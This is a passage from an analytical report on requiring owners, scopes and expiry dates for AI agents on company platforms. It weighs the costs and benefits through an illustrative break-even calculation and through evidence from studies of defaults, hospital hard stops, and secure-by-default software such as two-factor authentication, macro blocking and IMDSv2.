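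The proposed rule for platforms is stricter in that it would stop an agent with no record from running at all. It is also easier to enforce in that a company can check names against its own staff directory. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems that cross organisational boundaries. The invoice agent is in the first kind, which is easier to govern. If it began negotiating with suppliers' agents, its owner could still switch it off but would have no authority over those agents.

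In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption of their own ideas. They warned that information about agents could also reveal things about their users, and that governments or the companies running the agents might use it for surveillance. Chan and colleagues added in 2025 that reduced anonymity could hinder whistleblowing. An employee who uses an agent to collect evidence of misconduct may not want to enter the agent's purpose in a register her manager can read.

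None of these works tests whether identifiers reduce harm. In the *International AI Safety Report* of November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reviewed proposals for agent identities, permissions and logs and judged it "too early to assess" whether they would be effective or practical at scale. Microsoft made Entra Agent ID generally available five months later, so researchers now have a large system to study.

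### A break-even calculation

Until somebody measures the rule's effects, a rough calculation can show what would have to be true for its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. Every number here is invented for illustration.

If a company's staff create 1,000 agents in a year, and the form and renewals take ten minutes per agent, the staff time costs $10,000 at $60 an hour. If the expiry date wrongly stops 20 of those agents, and each stoppage costs $1,000, that adds $20,000. The rule would then cost the company $30,000 a year.

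Without the rule, 10% of the agents, or 100, would become orphaned, and each would have a 5% chance of causing an incident. The rule would catch half of these agents in time, preventing 50 × 5% = 2.5 incidents. Since the rule costs $30,000, it would break even if the average incident cost $30,000 ÷ 2.5 = $12,000. If the average incident cost $20,000, the rule would prevent $50,000 in losses, for a net saving of $20,000.

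The yearly gain is N × (p × c × h × L − t − s × K). N is the number of agents, p the share that would be orphaned, c the fraction of those caught, h the chance that an orphan causes an incident, and L the cost of an incident. t is the cost of staff time per agent in dollars, s the share of agents wrongly stopped, and K the cost of each stoppage. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Gain or loss at a lower value | Gain or loss at a higher value |
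|---|---|---|---|
| Agents created | 1,000 | 100: +$2,000 | 10,000: +$200,000 |
| Staff time per agent | 10 minutes | 2 minutes: +$28,000 | 30 minutes: $0 |
| Share orphaned | 10% | 2%: −$20,000 | 30%: +$120,000 |
| Fraction caught | 50% | 10%: −$20,000 | 90%: +$60,000 |
| Chance of an incident per orphan | 5% | 1%: −$20,000 | 10%: +$70,000 |
| Cost per incident | $20,000 | $1,000: −$27,500 | $500,000: +$1,220,000 |
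| Cost per wrongful stoppage | $1,000 | $100: +$38,000 | $10,000: −$160,000 |

The cost per incident affects the result most, mainly because its plausible range is so wide. The formula multiplies four inputs to get the benefit, so doubling any one of them would have the same effect. The cost of a wrongful stoppage has the second-largest effect. Staff time matters much less, though people are likely to complain about it most. Changing the number of agents never turns a gain into a loss.

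The 2024 CrowdStrike outage is a poor basis for estimating the cost of an incident this rule could prevent. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses at $5.4 billion to $10 billion and attribute them to "a single ungoverned automated agent", but the outage came from a faulty update by a well-known security company. Nobody had to search for the owner, so an owner field would not have prevented it.

Based on this calculation, it may make sense to treat agents differently according to how much damage they can do. If an incident costs only $1,000, the rule prevents $2,500 of harm, while the paperwork costs $10,000 even if the expiry date never stops anything by mistake. A lighter requirement can still be worthwhile. If the platform fills in the owner's name, the builder spends one minute checking it, and there is no expiry date, the requirement costs $1,000 a year. With incidents at $20,000, it would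 break even by catching one of the 100 orphaned agents.

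## Experiments on defaults, required choices and hard stops

Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of required owners, scopes or expiry dates on an agent platform. The closest evidence comes from employers that preset a choice for office staff or made them answer a question, and from hospitals that used software to refuse doctors' orders. These studies show how often people leave a preset value alone, whether they answer carelessly when required to answer, and what happens when a computer blocks someone who had a good reason to go ahead. They can't supply the numbers missing from the break-even calculation.

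### Automatic enrolment in retirement plans

The best-known research on defaults concerns the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account funded from the employee's pay and often by the employer too. In a traditional plan, a new employee who does nothing saves nothing. Under automatic enrolment, an employee who does nothing contributes at a preset rate to a preset fund, but she can change the rate or the fund, or leave the plan. Automatic enrolment is as strict as the pre-filled owner box on the finance manager's form.

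Madrian and Shea's 2001 study of a large American company compared staff who joined before and after it adopted automatic enrolment. They report, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2011), that the vast majority of participants kept the default contribution rate and investments, although only a tiny fraction of those who had enrolled themselves chose that investment mix. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) write in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* that automatic enrolment can raise participation among new staff by more than fifty percentage points, and that about three quarters of participants keep both defaults at first.

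Madrian and Shea's simulations also suggested that automatic enrolment might reduce total savings after a few years, compared with a plan that people had to join themselves. This was presumably because some people who would have picked a higher rate stayed at the preset one. An agent platform that fills in a twelve-month expiry date could have the same problem, because a builder who would have typed "end of the quarter" in a blank box may leave the longer date alone.

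A randomised trial in Afghanistan found an effect of similar size to the before-and-after comparisons, which can mislead if something else changed at the same time. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% matching payment would have. They attribute the effect mostly to people's preference for putting off effort and to the work of thinking through different savings plans. A builder in a hurry to get an agent running has both reasons to leave a preset value in place.

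These studies mainly measured who was in the plan, which is like counting agents with a name in the owner field. The difference in participation also narrows with time. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Metrick, 2005) reports that at three firms, participation under automatic enrolment stayed above 85% however long people had worked there. Without automatic enrolment, it rose from between 26% and 43% after six months to between 57% and 69% after three years.

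Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, measured retirement savings over employees' whole time at a firm. They compared 62,430 employees who joined nine firms in the year after an automatic policy began with 55,937 who had joined in the year before. Some firms had introduced automatic enrolment, some automatic escalation and some both. Under escalation, the contribution rate rises on set dates unless the employee objects. Extrapolating from employees' first year, and assuming that 85% would accept escalation, gave an average long-run gain in savings of 2.6% of income. Using what employees actually did, the researchers found a gain of 0.6%.

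Several things had reduced the savings. Employees without the automatic policies raised their own contributions and partly caught up. Only 40% of employees due for their first automatic increase accepted it. Many people left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and those who left withdrew 42% of account balances as cash. Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance of automatic increases is higher, at about 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. But using Vanguard's figures raised the estimate for firms with automatic increases by only 0.4% of income.

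Each escalation date is somewhat like a renewal date for which the platform has preselected "yes". In a wider group of 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. People evidently do override a default that recurs on a fixed date and changes their pay. Choi and colleagues suspect that acceptance was lower than at Vanguard because the dates were more noticeable. An owner who gets a clear warning that her agent will stop next week will probably act on it too, though she may only click "renew".

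They also call job changes a key weakness of the American retirement system, because that is when workers withdraw savings and their contribution rates drop back to the starting level. The invoice agent's problems also began when someone changed jobs.

### Making people answer

Carroll and colleagues studied an American financial services firm that had unintentionally used a required choice for 401(k) enrolment. Until November 1997, the firm gave each new full-time employee a form and 30 days to state whether they wanted to join the plan. It then moved enrolment to a phone line, and people who never called stayed out. The study compared 2,231 people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998. After three months, 69% of those given the form had enrolled, against 41% of those who had to call. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and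 5 after three and a half.

The firm also added loans and new funds when it switched, so this wasn't a clean test. Carroll and colleagues think the other changes made the plan more attractive, which would mean the form's true effect was larger than their estimate. Nobody can separate the effect of the question from the effect of the paper form, either.

On average, people with a deadline soon chose savings rates close to those that the phone group took up to thirty months to reach. Their choices also varied less once the researchers had allowed for pay, age and other characteristics. Both findings suggest that people weren't just writing down any number to be rid of the form, though Carroll and colleagues note that choices may have varied less because people ignored facts about their own situation. The form raised account balances only in the bottom half of savers. Balances relative to pay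 were much higher with the form at the 25th percentile, but almost the same at the 75th.

This is the most encouraging evidence for a required choice, but the form had advantages that a box on an agent platform lacks. New employees were deciding about their own money and had a month to do it. The form came in a packet with legally required tax and employment papers, and human resources staff followed up with anyone who was late. Only 5% of employees failed to return it, even though they faced no penalty. The finance manager would see the box while trying to get an invoice agent to run, and a careless answer would do her no harm.

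Carroll and colleagues also worked out when each arrangement is best. In their model, an employee starts at a default savings rate, and changing it takes more effort at some times than at others, such as during a busy week. If she changes it now, she makes the effort once and has the rate she wants from then on. If she waits, she loses a little more from having the wrong rate but may find an easier time to change it. Someone who gives too much weight to today's effort will keep waiting even when she would be better off making the change.

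In the model, a required choice works better when people procrastinate a lot and need very different things. A default works better when the person who designs it knows more about the right answer than the people choosing. By that reasoning, a purpose statement should be a required choice, because no preset text could describe both an invoice matcher and a travel assistant. Expiry seems better suited to a default, because a builder has little idea at the outset how long she will need the agent. The company can set a default of three months for any agent that writes to the ledger and let her request a different period.

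### Printers and thermostats

*Can Indifference Make the World Greener?* (Egebark and Ekström, 2013) reports the most convincing workplace trial of a default. The researchers switched the default on 25 printers in 18 departments of a large Swedish university from single-sided to double-sided printing, on randomly chosen dates. Anyone could still choose single-sided printing for a particular document with a mouse click. On the day of the switch, the number of sheets per printed page fell from about 0.85 to 0.73, and daily paper use dropped by 15% on average. The ratio was still at the lower level when the researchers collected more data, starting 28 weeks after the switch. Staff didn't offset the savings by printing more pages.

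The university's environmental coordinator had also emailed some departments asking staff to print double-sided, but the email had no measurable effect. A company that relies on reminders to get its agent records filled in should probably expect a similar result.

The printer default saved paper without further action from anyone, because the setting and the outcome were almost the same thing. An expiry date and an enforced limit on permissions also work this way, provided the platform acts on them, but an owner's name is only useful if someone does something further.

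Egebark and Ekström attribute their result to the number of people who hardly cared how their documents were printed. On two printers that kept detailed records, double-sided printing nearly doubled for the shortest documents but didn't change for those over 40 pages, where people presumably already had a preference. Perhaps the same would happen on an agent platform. A builder who needs full ledger access, or thinks she does, would get it whatever the default. The default would mostly affect builders who would have accepted whatever access came with the agent.

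Egebark and Ekström also asked the heads of 19 departments whether they would accept double-sided printing as the default, and 18 agreed. Yet none had bothered to make the change, which would save a typical department only about $60 a year. The researchers suggest that manufacturers should ship printers with double-sided printing already on. Administrators of an agent platform could likewise be willing to have a required owner field but never open the settings to turn it on.

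Departments that had chosen double-sided printing as the default differed from those that hadn't, so comparing their printers would have overstated the default's effect by 50%. Requiring an owner, a scope and an expiry date before an agent can run would likewise look more effective than it is if mostly careful companies adopted the requirement.

Changing a default too much can also weaken its effect. In winter, Brown and co-authors randomly changed the default settings of office thermostats in an OECD building and tracked the temperatures employees chose for six weeks. In the abstract of *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, they report that lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen temperature by 0.38°C on average. They attributed about two thirds of this reduction to the behaviour of office occupants. A 1°C cut reduced the chosen settings by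 more than a 2°C cut did. People who had often adjusted their thermostats before were less affected.

This suggests caution about very short default expiry periods. If a platform presets one week, builders who need an agent for a year may get used to changing the date and start entering the longest one allowed. A three-month preset might leave fewer agents running too long, though nobody has tested it.

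People who keep a default haven't necessarily agreed to it. *Nudgeable, to a degree* reports a similar experiment in university residence halls, where some residents left the temperature alone because they didn't believe they could change it. An employee listed by default as an agent's owner may likewise think the platform has assigned her the job, or may not have noticed that she is listed.

### Prescriptions with the answer filled in

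Hospital software is more like an agent platform, because a busy professional fills in a form that triggers an action. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes hospital record software with prompts of several strengths. Doctors could ignore a passive alert or close a soft stop without deciding anything, but they had to respond to a hard stop before they could continue. Other forms already had a quantity filled in, typically enough opioids for three, five or seven days.

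Montoy and colleagues (2020) tested preset quantities in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns of Opioid Prescribing in Emergency Departments*, a randomised study of 104 prescribers. For each extra tablet in the default, the prescribers ordered about 0.19 of a tablet more. The default affected their orders, but they didn't simply accept it. The study measured the quantity ordered, which is closer to the outcome than a name entered in an owner field, but doesn't show what happened to the patients.

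Doctors may also place a preset order without signing it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which offered primary care doctors an order with the recommended drug already ticked. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts. When they placed the preset order, they signed it only about a third of the time, so counting the orders placed would have overstated the number of prescriptions about threefold.

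The doctors mostly had good clinical reasons to hold off, such as wanting to repeat the measurement. But some of the errors reached patients. One patient wrote in after finding a drug on her medication list that she had never taken, and her doctor replied that he had probably ordered it at her last visit because of a misunderstanding. An agent platform that fills in answers for people can put false information in its records just as easily, and the invoice agent can't report the error as the patient did.

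Removing an option altogether has had more consistent results, though in only a few studies. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* (2020), a review, covers three studies in which hospitals took a test off the ordering system or off doctors' lists. In all three, doctors ordered fewer laboratory tests and spending fell. This resembles an enforced scope, in which the finance manager isn't offered full write access to the ledger. The savings don't show whether some patients went without a test they needed. An enforced scope carries a similar risk, because an agent without a permission it needs will fail at its job.

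Results are more mixed when software leaves the option in place. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* (2025), a review of attempts to stop doctors ordering low-value care, reports favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of alerts and 5 of 13 studies of order sets and preference lists, which arrange the choices a doctor sees. These counts treat small and large studies alike, so they don't give an average effect, but they do show that a hospital couldn't rely on an alert or a rearranged menu to work.

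### When the computer refuses

The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania wanted to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with a common antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned doctors who ordered both, but some doctors kept prescribing them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the researchers' test of a stronger measure.

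In August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to the usual phone call or to an alert that blocked the order. To get past the alert, a clinician had to call the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers call this a "nearly hard stop". Like a run gate, it withholds an action until someone meets a condition, but it applies when a person places an order, not to something already running.

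The alert had the intended effect on prescribing. It appeared 194 times, and in 57% of cases the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the comparison group, the computer recorded 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared, and the figure was 13.5%. The response was best in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the two groups still differed at the end.

The university's ethics board had at first doubted the trial because it seemed unethical to deny the alert to half of the clinicians. It later stopped the trial early to protect the patients whose clinicians had the alert. One patient had waited a day for warfarin and another had waited three days. A third had waited three days for the antibiotic, and a fourth, who was critically ill, hadn't received it as a preventive treatment. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed, and the hospitals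 went back to having a pharmacist call.

The alerts in the blocked group involved 52 patients, so there was about one serious delay for every 13 patients. The break-even calculation for agents assumed a far worse ratio, with 20 wrongful stoppages for every 50 orphaned agents caught, and still showed a gain because each stoppage cost only $1,000. The hospital couldn't accept even its lower rate because the next delay might have killed someone. An agent that sorts supplier invoices can be wrongly stopped fairly often without much harm, but one that dispatches ambulances can't, so its run gate would need a quick way for somebody on duty to keep it running.

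The trial measured what clinicians ordered, so we don't know whether fewer patients bled. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefit outweighed the delays. They had four reasons to worry about the alert but no count of the bleeding it had prevented. People who run strict controls are often in this position. The same would be true of a run gate, because nobody could identify the ledger entry that a stopped agent would have got wrong.

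Other hard stops have had better results. TechTarget's news article *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a Yale review of 32 articles. Of the 15 studies that measured how hospitals delivered care, 11 found an improvement. Half of the studies that measured patients' health had positive results. The article also gives higher overall percentages that are hard to reconcile with those counts, so the counts seem more reliable. The reviewers found that the successful hospitals had listened to users and revised their designs.

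Four studies in the review compared a hard stop with a soft stop, which the user can pass by giving a reason. The hard stop did better in three. The fourth study is the most like expiry, because it concerned orders to restrain a patient, which doctors must renew. Both kinds of alert led to more renewal orders than no alert, but the hard stop produced no more orders than the soft stop and no faster ones. If the same is true of agents, a company might get most of the benefit by warning owners well before the expiry date, and blocking the agent would matter mainly when its owner doesn't respond.

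A hard stop can also fail to produce the required information. One hospital made doctors state the purpose of chemotherapy before they could continue with a note. They documented the purpose no more often than before, and reported avoiding the template. In another study, researchers suspected staff of entering wrong values to keep the alert from appearing. A required purpose field for agents could fail in the same way as the chemotherapy one, since a builder who dislikes the form may be able to use a different platform.

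How often an alert appears seems to matter a great deal. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* describes an English hospital where doctors couldn't order any drug until they had completed a blood-clot assessment or overridden the alert and given a reason. The alert came up for every medicine. One doctor described entering a batch of drugs and forgetting the override on one of them, so the patient's potassium was never prescribed. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

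Letting people postpone the question doesn't necessarily help. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023), clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to alerts that didn't. But those who postponed an interruption saved no time, partly because it came back. The researchers suggest longer gaps between repeats or a limit on how many times an alert appears. An agent platform could send each owner a monthly list of agents due for renewal, with the riskiest at the top, instead of a separate interruption for each.

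### The dispute over the average effect

Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson combined 58 studies of defaults, which had 73,675 participants in total. In their summary for Columbia Business School, they report an average effect of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. If half of a group would have chosen an option anyway, an effect of 0.68 would raise that share to about three quarters.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) points out that the studies behind this average differed enormously. Their I² was 98%, meaning that an estimated 98% of the variation between their results came from real differences between the studies and not from chance. Many found no effect or the opposite of the expected one.

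Time pressure may explain some of the difference. In the experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial effect or none when they had longer. This might make a pre-filled expiry date more effective, since most builders will be in a hurry. A pre-filled owner is more of a problem, because a builder who hurries past her own name has hardly agreed to own the agent.

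Researchers disagree more sharply about nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens and colleagues combined more than 400 estimates and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people making the encouraged choice from half to about two thirds. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier and colleagues argued that this average was too high because journals are more likely to publish striking results. After they adjusted for this, the estimate was 0.04, enough to raise the share from 50% to just under 52%. Their estimate was higher for changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, but its range of uncertainty still extended to zero.

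The title of that reply overstates its results. An adjusted average near zero can include some nudges that work well and many that do nothing, and Maier and colleagues found that results still varied widely. The Swedish printers used less paper, and a low average that includes reminder letters doesn't change that. But publication bias is a good reason not to apply the 0.68 figure to an agent platform, since it came from pooling studies that researchers had chosen to write up.

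DellaVigna and Linos avoided much of this problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by using a complete set of trials, published or not, from two American government "nudge units". The 126 trials covered 23 million people. The nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a comparison group of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

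Most of the government trials changed the wording or design of a message, and hardly any changed a default, so they are better evidence about emails that ask staff to register their agents than about platforms that fill in the form by default. The 1.4-point effect suggests that a company relying on such an email would see only a small increase in registrations.

The pension estimates, by contrast, shrank because the later study measured what people had saved by the time they left, and the benefit was smaller there. The early finding that automatic enrolment gets many more people into the plan still stands. *The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, treats the smaller estimates as an example of the "Edlin factor", a discount that readers should apply to published effects. A discount was certainly due on the assumption that 85% of people would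 accept escalation. A trial on an agent platform could also overstate the benefit if it ended on the day the owner fields were filled in.

### From enrolling once to answering for an agent

Once an employer has enrolled someone in a retirement plan, payroll takes the contribution every month, so she saves even if she forgets about it. An agent's owner has to notice problems without being prompted, such as odd ledger entries in October. A default can put her name on the record, but defaults work because people don't pay attention, and an owner has to pay attention to what the agent does.

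The people a default adds may also be the least suited to that job. Automatic enrolment increases contributions most among people with little motivation to save, and Choi and colleagues think this is one reason so much of the money disappears when those people change jobs. Carroll and colleagues found that a required choice also brought less motivated savers into the plan earlier. On an agent platform, the people who would have recorded themselves as owners without the rule are probably the conscientious ones. The rule would add the others, and their agents may be no better supervised than before.

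The stakes also differ, because a new employee who fills in a pension form badly loses her own money, while the finance manager's mistakes harm other people. The good answers Carroll and colleagues found on the 401(k) forms are therefore weak evidence that builders will declare owners and scopes accurately.

People's tendency to do nothing helps with expiry only if the platform stops an agent when nobody answers the renewal request. If the platform renews agents automatically, the same tendency keeps an orphaned agent running for one three-month period after another.

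Enforced scope can work like a printer set to double-sided by default. If the manufacturer had made narrow access the default and required an IT ticket for anything more, the finance manager would probably have accepted narrow access on 1 March. That limit would still have protected the ledger in October without anyone needing to remember it.

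## What happened when software was made secure by default

Software is secure by default when its protections are already on and the user must act to weaken them. Software companies have changed protective settings for millions of customers at once, far more people than were in the experiments with printers and pension forms. The companies rarely published a comparison with a control group, and most of the figures come from them or from firms that sell security products. But some of the figures are counts of break-ins, which are a closer measure of harm than the share of people who kept a setting.

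### A second step at login

Two-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity at login, such as a code on a phone, so an attacker who has only the password can't get in. Few people turn it on unprompted. When Microsoft first offered it to all Office 365 and Microsoft 365 customers, fewer than 2% of monthly users had it turned on, according to Miller (2025), an analyst who follows the company.

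Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* announced that by the end of 2021 the company would automatically enrol another 150 million users in two-step verification and require it for 2 million YouTube creators. Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that the company had done both, and that compromised accounts among those users had fallen by 50%.

Kim doesn't make clear what Google compared. 9to5Google reported a comparison with people who weren't enrolled. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* described a drop among people who were, and noted that Google hadn't disclosed the number of compromised accounts. If 9to5Google is right, the result depends on whom Google chose to enrol, since people who keep a current phone number on their account may be more careful in other ways. If Engadget is right, attackers may have been less active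 that winter. Kim gives no figure for people locked out of their accounts.

Microsoft started with new customers, switching on "security defaults" in each one's directory from October 2019. These settings required a second login step when a login seemed risky, as well as newer login methods. In *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, reported that the settings protected more than 30 million organisations by May 2022, most of which had left them on. He also reported 80% less compromise in these organisations than among Microsoft's customers overall.

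The second step can't account for all of that 80%. Microsoft changed the login methods at the same time, and customers who joined after 2019 probably differed from older ones. Many of the newer customers may have been small firms with few accounts to attack, which would matter if Microsoft counted compromised organisations rather than accounts.

In June 2022 Microsoft started extending the defaults to long-standing customers who had never changed their security settings, and who together had 60 million accounts. It began with organisations that weren't using older login software, because the change might have broken that software. Administrators could accept at once, postpone for up to 14 days or opt out. Once the defaults were on, staff had 14 days to register a device. The 80% figure comes from before this extension, so it doesn't measure how well the defaults worked for these customers.

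There is better evidence that the second step itself prevents break-ins. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) used Microsoft specialists' reviews of business accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 to estimate how many accounts attackers had broken into across the whole population. The estimate was 1.0071% of accounts without the second step and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a 99.22% reduction in risk.

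Meyer and colleagues also looked at accounts whose passwords had leaked. They confirmed that attackers had tried the stolen password on 7,861 accounts that had the second step, which stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Employers who require a second step are probably careful about other things too, but that can't explain much of this result, because the attackers already had the right password. All six researchers worked at Microsoft.

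Google's 50% looks small beside these figures. One possible reason is that Google already asked for extra proof when a login seemed unusual, even from people who had never set up the second step. Automatic enrolment would then have added to protection that these people already partly had.

*Lessons Learnt from a 2FA roll out within a higher education organisation* (2020) reports that help requests about account breaches linked to phishing fell by 76% after a university made two-factor authentication compulsory for students and then staff. Requests about logging in also fell, from 856 in the last quarter of 2019, when the requirement took effect for most students, to 280 in the third quarter of 2020. But the pandemic began during this period, and the paper's percentages imply that total requests fell from about 8,200 to 5,000 a quarter by the spring, so part of the decline may have come from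 fewer people contacting the help desk.

### GitHub's requirement

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, made a second login step compulsory for people who contribute code. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2023) set 13 March as the start date. GitHub phased in the requirement, starting with groups of users whose privileges or actions on the site could affect many others.

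Nearly 95% of the contributors whom GitHub required to use two-factor authentication (2FA) in 2023 complied, according to its *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). Use of 2FA rose by 54% among all active contributors, including people who had only commented and didn't have to enrol.

GitHub's support load fell after it began requiring two-factor authentication, which is surprising for a compulsory control. It received a third fewer support tickets about two-factor authentication, and 54% fewer account-recovery tickets that needed substantial work from staff. GitHub had spent a year on research and design before the launch and had automated much of the recovery process. This redesign probably explains the drop better than the requirement does, so a company that copied only the requirement should expect more tickets.

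GitHub also asked users to check their setup 28 days after enrolling, and says this helped 25% of users fix a mistake or replace a lost device before it locked them out. An agent platform could add a similar check. The finance manager hardly knew on 1 March whether she would keep the invoice agent, but four weeks later she could have confirmed that she was still the right owner and that the agent still needed full access to the ledger.

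GitHub gives no figure for compromised accounts, but its adoption figures are still fairly good evidence of protection because Meyer and colleagues and others have measured how much a second login step reduces break-ins. Nobody has measured whether owner fields reduce incidents, so a platform that reports an owner for 95% of its agents has not shown that this makes incidents less frequent.

Microsoft has since made the second login step compulsory too. It finished requiring the step for logins to the portal of Azure, its cloud service, in March 2025, and began extending the requirement in October 2025 to people who manage Azure through other tools. Neither phase covers the accounts that software uses to log in. A program can't confirm a login on a phone, so the best-tested protection for employees' accounts doesn't work for an agent with its own identity.

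### Office macros and the files that replaced them

A macro is a small program inside a document. Criminals used to email Office files with malicious macros and persuade the recipient to run them. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that a user who opens such a file sees a warning that Microsoft has blocked the macro, with a button linking to an article about the risk.

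The block soon caused problems for legitimate users. In July Microsoft reversed it, saying that it was responding to feedback and would make the feature easier to use, according to ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022). Microsoft had restored the block by 22 July, but in the meantime everyone lost the protection because some customers had complained. A vendor that introduced a run gate for agents would need a way to fix individual problems without switching off the gate for all its customers.

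*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the email security company Proofpoint, reports that the use of macros in malicious campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using the most common type of macro fell from just under 70 to just over 21, according to Computer Weekly. The measurement ended before the July reversal, and the block had begun reaching users only in 2022, so many attackers seem to have reacted to the announcement. The 66% figure also includes an older type of macro that Microsoft said in October 2021 it would disable.

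The same criminals could still send other types of file. According to Information Security Buzz, Proofpoint found that campaigns using ISO files, which hold a copy of a whole disk, rose by more than 150% over the period, and that the use of Windows shortcut files rose by 1,675%. The second figure is an almost eighteenfold increase, but without the starting count it could mean a few campaigns or hundreds. Wixey, of the security company Sophos, reported a similar change in the files Sophos detected, with fewer common Office formats and more archives and disk images. Archives can be harder for security software to inspect.

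The block therefore stopped the method of attack it targeted. Nobody in this dispute counted infected computers before and after it, so we can't tell how much of the benefit remained once attackers switched to other files.

Attackers will also look for ways around controls on agents. An attacker who can't take over an orphaned agent may steal an employee's password instead. But much of the trouble with orphaned agents comes from neglect. The invoice agent posted bad entries because the tax codes had changed. An agent like that won't look for another way into the ledger if it loses its write access. For that kind of failure, the macro figures probably understate how much controls would help.

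### Public storage buckets

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stores customers' files in containers called buckets. A customer who sets one up carelessly can leave it open to anyone on the internet. *Advanced Notice* (AWS, 2022) announced that all new buckets would block public access automatically. Buckets made through AWS's website had done so since 2018, and the change added buckets made by programs. AWS had applied it in every region by 28 April 2023 and left existing buckets as they were (AWS, 2023).

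Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) examined thousands of organisations that use its monitoring products. The share of storage buckets with a public-access block rose from 73% to 79% in a year, but the share that were public fell only from 1.5% to 1.48%.

These numbers are consistent. Most of the newly protected buckets would never have been public, and the default couldn't close old buckets that already were. Some customers also make buckets public on purpose, for example to host website images. The security company Tenable found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public buckets it scanned between October 2024 and March 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. To judge the default, we would need to know how the number of public buckets containing sensitive data changed, and the published figures don't track that.

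The result was better at Microsoft, which began blocking public access by default on new Azure storage accounts in November 2023. Datadog found that the public share of Azure storage containers fell from 5% to 2.6% between its 2023 and 2024 studies. A default for new accounts can't close old containers, so the share must have fallen because customers closed some of them to the public, new private containers diluted the total, or Datadog's customer base had changed.

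Tafani-Dereeper reports for Datadog, in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, that by October 2025 adoption of public-access blocks was levelling off and organisations were still leaking medical and financial records from public storage. He recommends that companies apply the block to whole accounts, which also covers buckets they made before April 2023.

### The slow replacement of a weak service

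AWS also rents out virtual computers, called instances. Software on an instance can ask a "metadata service" at a fixed internal address for information, including temporary credentials for the customer's other systems. This creates an opening for attackers:

1. The attacker finds a web application on the instance that will fetch an address a visitor gives it.
2. The attacker gives it the address of the metadata service.
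3. The application fetches the credentials and hands them over.

Datadog's *State of AWS Security* links this technique to several well-known incidents, including the breach at the bank Capital One. In 2019 AWS released a second version of the service, IMDSv2, which requires software to open a session before requesting anything. A tricked application usually can't do that. But AWS kept the old version available, and customers had to block it themselves. In that early Datadog survey, 93% of instances still allowed the old version.

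AWS then changed the defaults in steps. In late 2022 it let customers mark a machine image, the template for an instance, so that every instance made from it would block the old version, and it marked its own popular Linux image this way. In March 2024 it added an account setting that made version 2 the default for all new instances, although customers had to turn it on separately in each region (AWS, 2024). According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default*, instance types released from mid-2024 would use only version 2.

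Datadog reported that the share of instances refusing the old version rose from 21% in 2023 to 32% in 2024. By October 2025 it was 50%, according to Tafani-Dereeper, and Datadog's 2026 study didn't update the figure. One specialist quoted in the 2024 study had expected the share to level off soon, so the defaults and the publicity had more effect than he predicted. But half of the instances still allowed the old version six years after AWS released its replacement.

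In 2024, Datadog found that 42% of instances launched in the previous two weeks blocked the old version, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. While 23% of organisations had blocked it on every instance, 22% hadn't blocked it on any, which suggests that the attention of each company's staff still mattered a great deal.

Need for the old version does not explain most of the delay. On 70% of instances, software had used only version 2 for two weeks, but just 32% of instances had blocked the old version. Another 38% could apparently have blocked it without breaking anything. A two-week period could miss jobs that run once a month, but such jobs seem unlikely to explain most of the gap.

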